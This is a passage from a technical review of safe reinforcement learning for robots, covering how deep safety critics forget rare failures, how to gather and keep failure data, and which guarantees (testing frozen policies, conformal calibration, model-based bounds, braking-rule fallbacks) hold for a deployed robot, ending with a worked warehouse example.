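Near the end of training, violations made up less than 1% of SAC-FPI's stored samples in nearly all environments, and the share was about ten times higher with the dual policy in most of them. In four navigation environments, the researchers also compared predictions for 100,000 states with values calculated from the recorded trajectories. The errors formed a sharp, symmetric peak around zero with the dual policy and were more widely spread without it.

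Averaged over all environments, SAC-FDPI had the fewest violations of the nine methods tested, and its return was close to the highest. On PointGoal, the average number of unsafe steps per episode was 0.09 with the dual policy and 0.61 without it. On PointPush, the averages were 0.44 and 0.78, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. On the HalfCheetah speed-limit task, the average was 0.00 with or without the dual policy, so a policy can become and stay safe without it.

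These measurements support the paradox better than the theorems do, because they show a difference in the error itself. They don't prove that the number of violations is the only cause, since the dual policy also changes which states the data cover. Another test, on eight environments, partly fits the explanation. When the dual policy became active at 90% safe pairs instead of 98%, the average cost (relative to that of a standard algorithm) fell from 0.007 to 0.001. At 50%, it rose to 0.020, mostly because of a single environment. The researchers suggest that the data may then differ too much from the main policy's own.

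Because the dual policy deliberately steers through hazards, Yang, Teh and colleagues intend the method only for training in a simulator.

### Learning from failures first

Two systems from 2020 collect failures before the agent starts its real task. In one, SQRL (Srinivasan et al.), the agent first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator. It prefers actions with a predicted risk just below the threshold, so the data cover the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The critic learns from recent filtered policies, because data from an early, unsafe policy can make a safe action look dangerous if the agent took a risky one afterwards.

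The agent then learns the target task with the filter in place. The published procedure does not update the critic during this phase, so the critic's estimates of danger are based entirely on the practice phase. The safety theorem therefore needs its assumption about coverage as well as an exact critic.

| Agent | Practice task | Target task |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Walk at 0.3 m/s | Walk at 0.4 m/s |
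| Four-legged robot | Normal foot friction | 25% more friction |
| Robot hand | Turn a cube by a quarter turn | Turn it by one and a half quarter turns |

A higher speed or a larger rotation takes the agent into new states, which is a problem of coverage. A change in friction, however, can change the outcome of the same action in the same state. Suppose the corridor floor becomes slippery, and every step has a 10% chance of going the wrong way. An exact critic for the filtered agent on the old floor assigns a risk of 0 to the step from position 1 towards the exit, but on the slippery floor that step leads straight off the cliff 10% of the time. The prediction is wrong even though the old data cover every position and action.

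Srinivasan and colleagues report that their method also worked with the extra friction, so a moderate change need not make the critic useless. In the cube task, the hand dropped the cube less often with their method than with any other, although an unconstrained algorithm rotated it better. They leave the handling of unfamiliar states and actions to future work. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared this type of critic with the exact solution of a simple control problem. The critic mostly identified the right states as safe, but the result depended heavily on the threshold, and a threshold chosen for the practice task may not suit the next one.

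For Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused failures. In the navigation tasks, a simple controller started from random places and headed for the nearest obstacle. In the tasks with objects, when the arm was close enough to knock something over, they added noise to its movements.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 (5.7%) |
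| Object extraction | 20,000 | 363 (1.8%) |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 (17.3%) |
| Physical robot arm | 6,000 | 649 (10.8%) |

These recordings stay in the critic's training data, and the critic keeps learning while the agent practises its task. On object extraction, performance was much worse without the initial training and only a little worse without the later updates. As few as 1,000 recorded transitions gave good results on that task. At the same rate of violations, those transitions would contain only about 18 failures.

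Thananjeyan and colleagues write that the method protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy reduces the predicted risk, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. Their records show how often the first condition failed. In the ordinary maze and object extraction tasks, the recovery policy was already active during most violations, so the critic had recognised the danger, though perhaps too late. On the physical arm, the recovery policy was not active during any violation, so the critic had missed them all, even though more than a tenth of its initial data showed violations.

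The agent trained in the same environment the recordings came from, so these experiments don't test how the critic handles a change in physics. Continued updates would let the critic adapt, but only after the agent had experienced some of the new failures.

### Signs of shift

Engineers can't calculate the coverage coefficient exactly from data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists approximate substitutes, including estimated density ratios and the effective sample size. To obtain the latter, engineers weight each sample by how much more often the new policy would visit it, then calculate

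(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example with C = 50, a set of 1,000 samples contains ten from the badly covered region, each with a weight of 50. The other 990 each have a weight of about 0.5. The effective sample size is about 40, so the set is roughly as informative about the new policy as 40 samples drawn from that policy. For a real robot, the weights have to be estimated, and the estimates are least reliable in regions with the least data.

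The share of violations in each training batch is easier to track. If the agent in Navigation 1 completed 100,000 more steps without a violation, the original 455 violations would fall from 5.7% of the stored data to 0.4%. A random batch of 1,000 transitions would then contain about four violations instead of 57.

A drop in the number of blocked actions can mean that the policy has learned to avoid danger or that the critic no longer detects it. To tell which, engineers can keep some recorded failures out of training and regularly check the risk the critic predicts for the last action before each failure. The risk of that action hardly depends on what the policy would do next, so a fall in the predicted risk is a sign of forgetting. Agreement between several critics can't replace this check, because they can all forget the same failures.

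### Gathering failures, keeping them or staying close to the data

If a good simulator exists, engineers can use it to gather new failures throughout training, with a dual policy or a simple controller that heads for obstacles. The critic then gets examples that match the current policy. How useful these examples are for a physical robot depends on how closely the simulator matches real physics, as the slippery corridor illustrates.

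Keeping old failures in the training data requires no extra resources and works on real robots. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid filter retains earlier unsafe and near-boundary transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* stores safe and unsafe transitions separately, which keeps unsafe examples in training even when violations become rare. An old transition remains valid as long as the physics stays the same, because a bootstrapped target can use the current policy's next action instead of the recorded one.

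However, storing failures and successes separately can distort the risk estimates. If an action fails in 10 of 1,000 attempts and every batch draws equally from the failures and the successes, a critic trained without correcting for this sampling learns a risk of 50% instead of 1%. This error is on the cautious side, but the critic's output does not estimate the action's actual probability of failure.

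Old data also become less useful when the environment changes. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that existing safe methods then tended to forget much of what they had learned. Replaying old experience reduced the forgetting, but in one set of tasks it also gave the lowest final reward. Constraint violations were low in those tasks partly because the constraint limited speed and the robot, which learned slowly, also moved slowly.

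Designers can instead restrict the policy to states and actions that the data cover. If the policy in the earlier example could spend at most 5% of its time in the region that makes up 1% of the data, its average error would be at most 0.05 instead of 0.5. Designers have to set this limit relative to the critic's training data, because a limit relative to the previous policy lets the shift accumulate over successive updates. The restriction also rules out safe behaviour that the data don't contain. For example, a robot that has only practised walking at 0.3 m/s might never be allowed to reach 0.4 m/s.

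## Guarantees a deep safety critic can support

An engineer who gathers failures, keeps old ones and stops the policy from drifting may still not know how often the finished robot will fail. The tabular and linear theorems don't provide this failure rate, because a deep critic breaks at least one of their premises. Other approaches rest on premises that engineers can more easily check or control.

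| Approach | What it guarantees | What must hold | Main cost | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a frozen policy | A limit on failures per episode | Independent test episodes that match real use | Hundreds or thousands of episodes | The policy, filter or environment changes |
| Calibrate the critic's output | Estimates that are cautious enough in a stated share of cases | New cases resemble the calibration cases | True outcomes for held-out cases | The policy, threshold or environment changes |
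| Estimate costs from episodes | The next policy probably meets an average-cost limit | Bounded costs, a smooth policy, a safe or nearly safe start | Many new episodes per update | At the next update |
| Learn a calibrated model | Every policy during learning meets an average-cost limit | Error bounds that contain the true dynamics, a safe starting policy | Strong assumptions, heavy computation | The dynamics change |
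| Prove a certificate or fallback | No violation from the states it covers | Correct limits on the system's behaviour | A proof, and more cautious behaviour | The system leaves those limits |
| Fix the critic's features | The bounds of the linear theorems | Features that can represent all the required values | Far more episodes than is practical | The features change |

### Testing a frozen policy

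The most direct approach is to test the policy, critic and filter together. The engineer freezes every weight and threshold, runs independent episodes from the starting conditions the robot will meet in use, and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of no failures in 300 episodes is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p = 0.99%. So 300 episodes without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on p.

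This bound doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) derives an equivalent result for learned safety filters. That result also covers tests with failures. One failure in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

The bound applies only to the policy tested, and every training update produces a new policy. To cover 1,000 successive policies jointly with 95% confidence, the engineer can divide the 5% error allowance equally among them. With 300 failure-free episodes each, the bound for every policy is then about 3.25%. Lowering it to 1% takes 986 failure-free episodes per policy, or nearly a million in total. A physical robot can also fail during these tests, because it has to run each policy before anyone knows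 how safe it is.

Repeated testing also weakens the result if the engineer doesn't account for it. A policy with a true failure probability of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 episodes without a failure. If an engineer retrains and tests until a policy passes, and all the policies are this unsafe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 20 passes. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% among them.

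### Calibrating the critic's output

A test of the whole system doesn't show which of the critic's predictions to trust. Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a critic's estimates, based on its errors in cases that it did not see during training. It works as follows:

1. Collect *n* such cases and find the true value for each.
2. Record how much safer the critic made each case look than it was. If the estimate was cautious, record zero.
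3. Sort these errors and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. Add *q* to every new risk estimate, or subtract it if higher values mean safer.

With 99 cases and α = 0.05, *q* is the 95th smallest error. If the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability, the new error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks (ignoring ties). It therefore exceeds *q* at most 5% of the time. This argument works for any neural network.

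The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this average from a guarantee for the set actually drawn. With 99 calibration cases, about one set in 20 gives a true coverage below 91%. Larger sets reduce this variation.

Tabbara and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car that must overtake another vehicle while avoiding a third. Their critic estimates how close the car will come to a collision or the edge of the road if a learned safe policy takes over. They trained five critics with different random seeds and calibrated each on 10,000 states, each from a different trajectory. At α = 0.06, the margins ranged from 0.87 to 2.37, on a scale where the safest possible value is 10.

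Without a filter, the car had violations in 46% of 50 test runs. The calibrated filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%, depending on the critic. The critic with the largest margin had the most violations. A larger margin makes the safe policy take over earlier, in states that its training data hardly cover, and Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this sometimes caused unsafe behaviour. They also acknowledge that the deployed filter may violate exchangeability, because they collected the calibration states with a different switching threshold.

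They therefore test the final policy after calibration. The best critic had one violation in 50 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 9% on the violation rate. This bound is optimistic because it ignores that the critic was chosen as the best of five. Calibration helps choose a threshold, but the safety claim depends on the test.

#### Failures as yes-or-no outcomes

A critic that predicts failure probability has a further problem, because each calibration run provides only a 0 or a 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.05 for every case and 3% of the calibration runs fail. At α = 0.05, the margin is zero, because the outcome is at or below the prediction in 97% of runs. The interval is valid for outcomes, but it doesn't show whether a given action has a risk of 0.05 or 0.50.

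Calibrating only on failures avoids this. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on trajectories in which a robot spilled something, and assigns a higher score when the model predicted a lower risk for the action that caused the spill. With 99 such failures and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest predicted risk. If future failures are exchangeable with the recorded ones, the filter accepts a failure-causing action with probability at most 5%. The probability of failure per episode also depends on how often the policy proposes such actions.

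#### Sequences of states and changing policies

An error rate of 6% per state allows an average of 12 overoptimistic estimates in a 200-step episode. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) instead treats each run as one case and records its largest error. The study measures error in the estimated state of the system. The resulting margin covers the error at every sampled moment of a new run with the stated probability. The method needs calibration runs in which the engineer knows the full state.

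Policy updates are harder to handle. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. Its method adds an offset for how much the next policy could change the scores. For a deep critic, the engineer would have to bound that change, which again requires predicting what an untested policy will do.

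The margin can also adapt while the robot is running. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, make the filter more cautious after each error and relax it when there are none. Over T steps, the share of errors differs from the target α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (Tλ)

where α₁ is the starting level and λ is the size of the adjustments. With α = α₁ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the error rate over 1,000 steps is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. This holds without exchangeability.

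However, an "error" in this theorem means the critic's estimate, even after subtracting the margin, is more optimistic than its own target one step later. The theorem therefore limits only how often the critic's estimates are inconsistent in this way. Huriot and colleagues call their result a soft safety guarantee, and they don't certify the policy that takes over when the filter intervenes. In two simulated navigation tasks, their method had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold.

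### Estimating costs directly from episodes

Unlike calibration and testing, which describe an existing policy, *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee about the next policy. Its algorithm, RL-SGF, does not use a critic. The agent runs N episodes with its current policy, averages the discounted costs to estimate the constraint value, and uses the same episodes to estimate how changing the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses an update that should keep the constraint value at or below zero.

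If N is large enough, the next policy meets the constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The proof requires bounded rewards and costs, a limit on the size of each update, and a policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its parameters. A neural policy can meet these conditions. The method may also subtract a deep critic's prediction for each state from the observed returns to make its estimates less noisy. As long as that prediction is bounded, errors in it don't bias the estimates, so they mainly affect how many episodes the agent needs.

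The number of episodes is the main obstacle. One part of the requirement is

N > 2σ² ln(1/δ) / M²

where σ is the largest possible discounted cost and M measures how much room the policy has before it breaks the constraint. In the paper's first navigation task, σ is about 32, and M is at most about 0.16 for very small updates. With δ = 0.05, the agent would need more than 230,000 episodes before each update. The researchers used 100.

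Still, 99.96% of the policies during training were estimated to satisfy the safety constraint, compared with 99.88% for Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation and at most 85.37% for a Lagrangian method. With 400 episodes per update, all of them were. The researchers suggest that their bound may be conservative for this task, which is plausible, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that the policies are safe at the sample sizes they used.

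The constraint itself is also weaker than it looks. Each step inside an obstacle incurs a penalty of 1 − β, and each safe step earns a credit of up to β. By the paper's formula without discounting, a policy that meets the constraint over T steps avoids collisions with probability at least 1 − βT. In the first task, β = 0.01 and T = 50, so the guaranteed probability is only 50%. For the second robot, β = 0.05, and the formula gives −150%, which guarantees nothing.

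### Moving the assumption to a model of the environment

An agent with a calibrated model of its environment's dynamics can check a policy before running it. In *ACTSAFE* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues model the next state with a Gaussian process, which gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation for every state and action. They prove that, with high probability, the true dynamics always lie within β standard deviations of the mean. The agent can then calculate a policy's expected cost under the worst dynamics in that range.

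The agent starts with a known set of safe policies. It adds a policy only if a similar one already in the set has a low enough worst-case cost after allowing for how much the two differ. Within this set, it first chooses policies that visit states where the model is uncertain, because better predictions there allow the set to grow. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the limit.

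The theorem assumes that noise is Gaussian and that the dynamics and costs change at a limited rate. It also assumes that the complexity of the true dynamics, measured with a similarity function called a kernel, is at most B. The designer must choose the kernel and know B. The number of exploration episodes needed for a near-optimal policy grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

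#### Sampling possible worlds

Finding the worst dynamics in the range is usually intractable, so *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws a finite number of dynamics from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent lowers its cost limit slightly to allow for that distance. The paper bases its guarantee for the whole learning process on this argument.

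The required precision is extreme. If a task has 100 steps, four state variables, a largest cost of 1 per step, a noise level of 0.01 and a starting policy whose expected cost is 1 below the limit, ζ must be less than 0.0000005. The number of samples must be at least about

ln(1/δ) · exp(D(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))

where D is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even if φ were zero, four state variables with B = 3 and δ = 0.05 would require about 200 million samples. With 45 variables, B = 1 would already require about 18 billion.

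The researchers used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments. The agent stayed within its cost limit in every episode on two simple control tasks, while a version that checked only the mean prediction did not. The researchers describe the number of samples in the theorem as a conservative worst case, required for a formal guarantee that covers such a general class of problems. The good results therefore support the method, but the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions.

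#### What the neural versions leave out

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. The worst case is then the worst of a few trained networks, and the theorem applies only if this set contains the true dynamics. They also allow a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which the agent collects data without a safety penalty, noting that a network with random starting weights can't ensure safety without prior knowledge. After the warm-up, the agent had significantly fewer violations than earlier methods in simulated navigation tasks, but earned slightly less reward than one of them.

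*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* also tests a neural version of its method on a remote-controlled race car that receives 45 measurements 60 times a second. After training on recorded drives, the system improved its driving while keeping the cost within the limit in all three training runs, whereas a version that used the critics' average had higher costs. Being cautious when the critics disagree can therefore help on real hardware, but the theorem doesn't cover the ensemble of critics.

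*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) includes a cost critic in its proof. The agent adds the cost it has already incurred to the critic's pessimistic forecast and switches to a known policy if the total reaches the limit. A penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty makes the forecast pessimistic. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, the theorem's penalty factor is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 6 to the cost of a step, so the agent would nearly always follow the known policy.

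### Certificates and fallback controllers

A model with known limits can support the stronger claim that the system never enters an unsafe state. In the corridor, the engineer only has to check that the filter allows no step to the cliff from positions 1, 2 or 3. This check is valid even if the critic's values are wrong, because it tests the filter's decisions directly.

Engineers can't check every state when states are continuous. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) says that a learned certificate has no guarantee on its own, and describes ways to verify one after training. Some methods run the system many times, which again gives a statistical guarantee. Others check the certificate's condition at a grid of points and use a limit on how quickly it can change to cover the gaps. Still others calculate which states the system could reach from a whole set of starting states,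 although passing that set through a neural network is difficult.

A grid quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. Suppose the condition's value must be at least 0 everywhere and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, it is enough to check that the value is at least 0.05 at every grid point. When each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any variable, this takes 2,500 points for two variables and about 10^17 for ten, the number of variables in Tabbara and colleagues' driving task.

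*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most existing certification methods assume full knowledge of the system and rely on exact solvers, whose running time grows exponentially for deep networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces the work by verifying the certificate while the system runs, and only for the region the system is predicted to enter next. This can detect an invalid certificate in time to react, but the system still needs a safe way to respond.

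#### A braking rule

A separately proved fallback can provide that response. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and can always brake at 2 metres per second squared. If it accelerates at its maximum of 1 metre per second squared for the next tenth of a second, it will travel 0.205 metres, reach 2.1 metres per second, and need another 1.10 metres to stop. A rule that lets it accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is at least 1.31 metres away guarantees that it can still stop. If the distance is shorter, the robot brakes.

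The learned policy and critic can change without affecting the robot's guarantee, provided they can't override the braking rule. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes an earlier formal proof that adding verified safety controls to the learning process preserves their guarantees. The robot's guarantee would no longer hold if the brakes or the floor changed. If the robot could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it would need 2.41 metres to stop, and the old rule would let it hit the obstacle. The guarantee also depends on stationary obstacles and an accurate distance sensor.

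A fallback can be too restrictive. Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock as open problems for filters that enforce hard limits. Feasibility fails when no action satisfies every limit, and deadlock occurs when the system stops making progress. The warehouse robot might wait forever behind a crate that nobody moves, which is safe for the robot but may not be acceptable to its users.

### Fixed features and very wide networks

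Engineers can also change the critic to fit the theorems, either by freezing every layer except the last or by making the network wide enough for neural tangent kernel theory to apply.

| Premise | Linear layer on frozen features | Very wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | Restored | Approximately restored if the features barely change |
| Realizability | Not guaranteed | Depends on the network's starting features |
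| Coverage or honest widths | Widths are valid if the other conditions of the linear theorem hold | Data coverage is not restored, and widths need similar conditions |
| Stable updates | Restored for methods with a linear proof | Possible under extra conditions on the data and training |
| A known safe fallback | Needed separately | Needed separately |

With frozen features, Kitamura and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes that use only the safe policy grows from 1.25 million in the example with five features to about 168 billion for a last layer with 256 features.

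For a wide network, an engineer can check whether the features stay fixed by comparing the critic's gradients at the same states before and after training. Large changes would mean the theory does not apply to that network. Even if the changes are small, they support only the premise that the features stay fixed, and the network could still lack data on dangerous actions.

### Design guidance and safety claims

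Few of the theorems discussed so far apply to a working deep critic, but they can still help designers. In the words of As and colleagues, their idealised algorithm "gives key insights that guide our practical implementation". One such insight is to be pessimistic about uncertain dynamics. With Gaussian processes, removing the pessimism led to costs during learning that the full method avoided. On the race car, replacing a cautious estimate with an average also raised costs. Both experiments compare the same system with and without pessimism, so they are good evidence that this idea from the theory is useful.

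A regulator or customer wants to know how often a specific robot will fail, and a theorem with false premises can't establish that, even if it inspired the design. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' bound inspired a system that worked well, but the bound's value was in the thousands, too large to show how often the system would fail. A safety claim should therefore rest on evidence about the deployed system or on a proof whose premises the engineer has checked for that system. Testing alone is too expensive to establish very low failure rates, so a checked proof is most valuable where failures would be most serious.

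### One critic in a warehouse

Suppose the warehouse robot carries stacked crates and uses cameras. A deep critic predicts the risk that an action will make the robot drop a crate, and a filter blocks actions with a predicted risk above 0.1. The engineers want to limit both dropped crates and collisions.

For collisions with stationary obstacles, they use the braking rule and measure the braking distance on the actual floor with the heaviest load. Their safety claim then also covers the period when the policy is still learning. However, hard braking can tip the crates, so they train the policy in a simulator first and let the critic learn from both sharp turns and sudden stops.

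The engineers then record 99 dropped crates in separate simulated runs and find the action that caused each drop. The fifth-lowest predicted risk among these actions is 0.04, so they lower the filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.04. The policy will behave differently with the new threshold, and real crates may not slide like simulated ones, so the engineers treat it as a design choice rather than a guarantee.

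Next, they freeze the whole system and test it in the warehouse with the usual mix of loads. They plan for two attempts and allow a 2.5% error for each, so 368 trips without a dropped crate would show a failure probability below 1%. In the first attempt, the robot drops a crate on trip 212. They add the failure to the training data, retrain, freeze the system again, and complete 368 new trips without a failure. They can now claim with 95% confidence that this version drops a crate on fewer than 1% of trips under the tested conditions. If they update the network the next night, they need a new test.

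At 200 trips a day, a 1% limit still allows an average of two dropped crates a day. That may be acceptable for boxes of paper, but not for collisions. To show by testing alone that the robot averages less than one collision a year, the engineers would need about 219,000 trips without a collision, or three years of operation with the system unchanged. They therefore have to base the claim about collisions on the braking rule, and deal separately with anything the rule doesn't cover, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.
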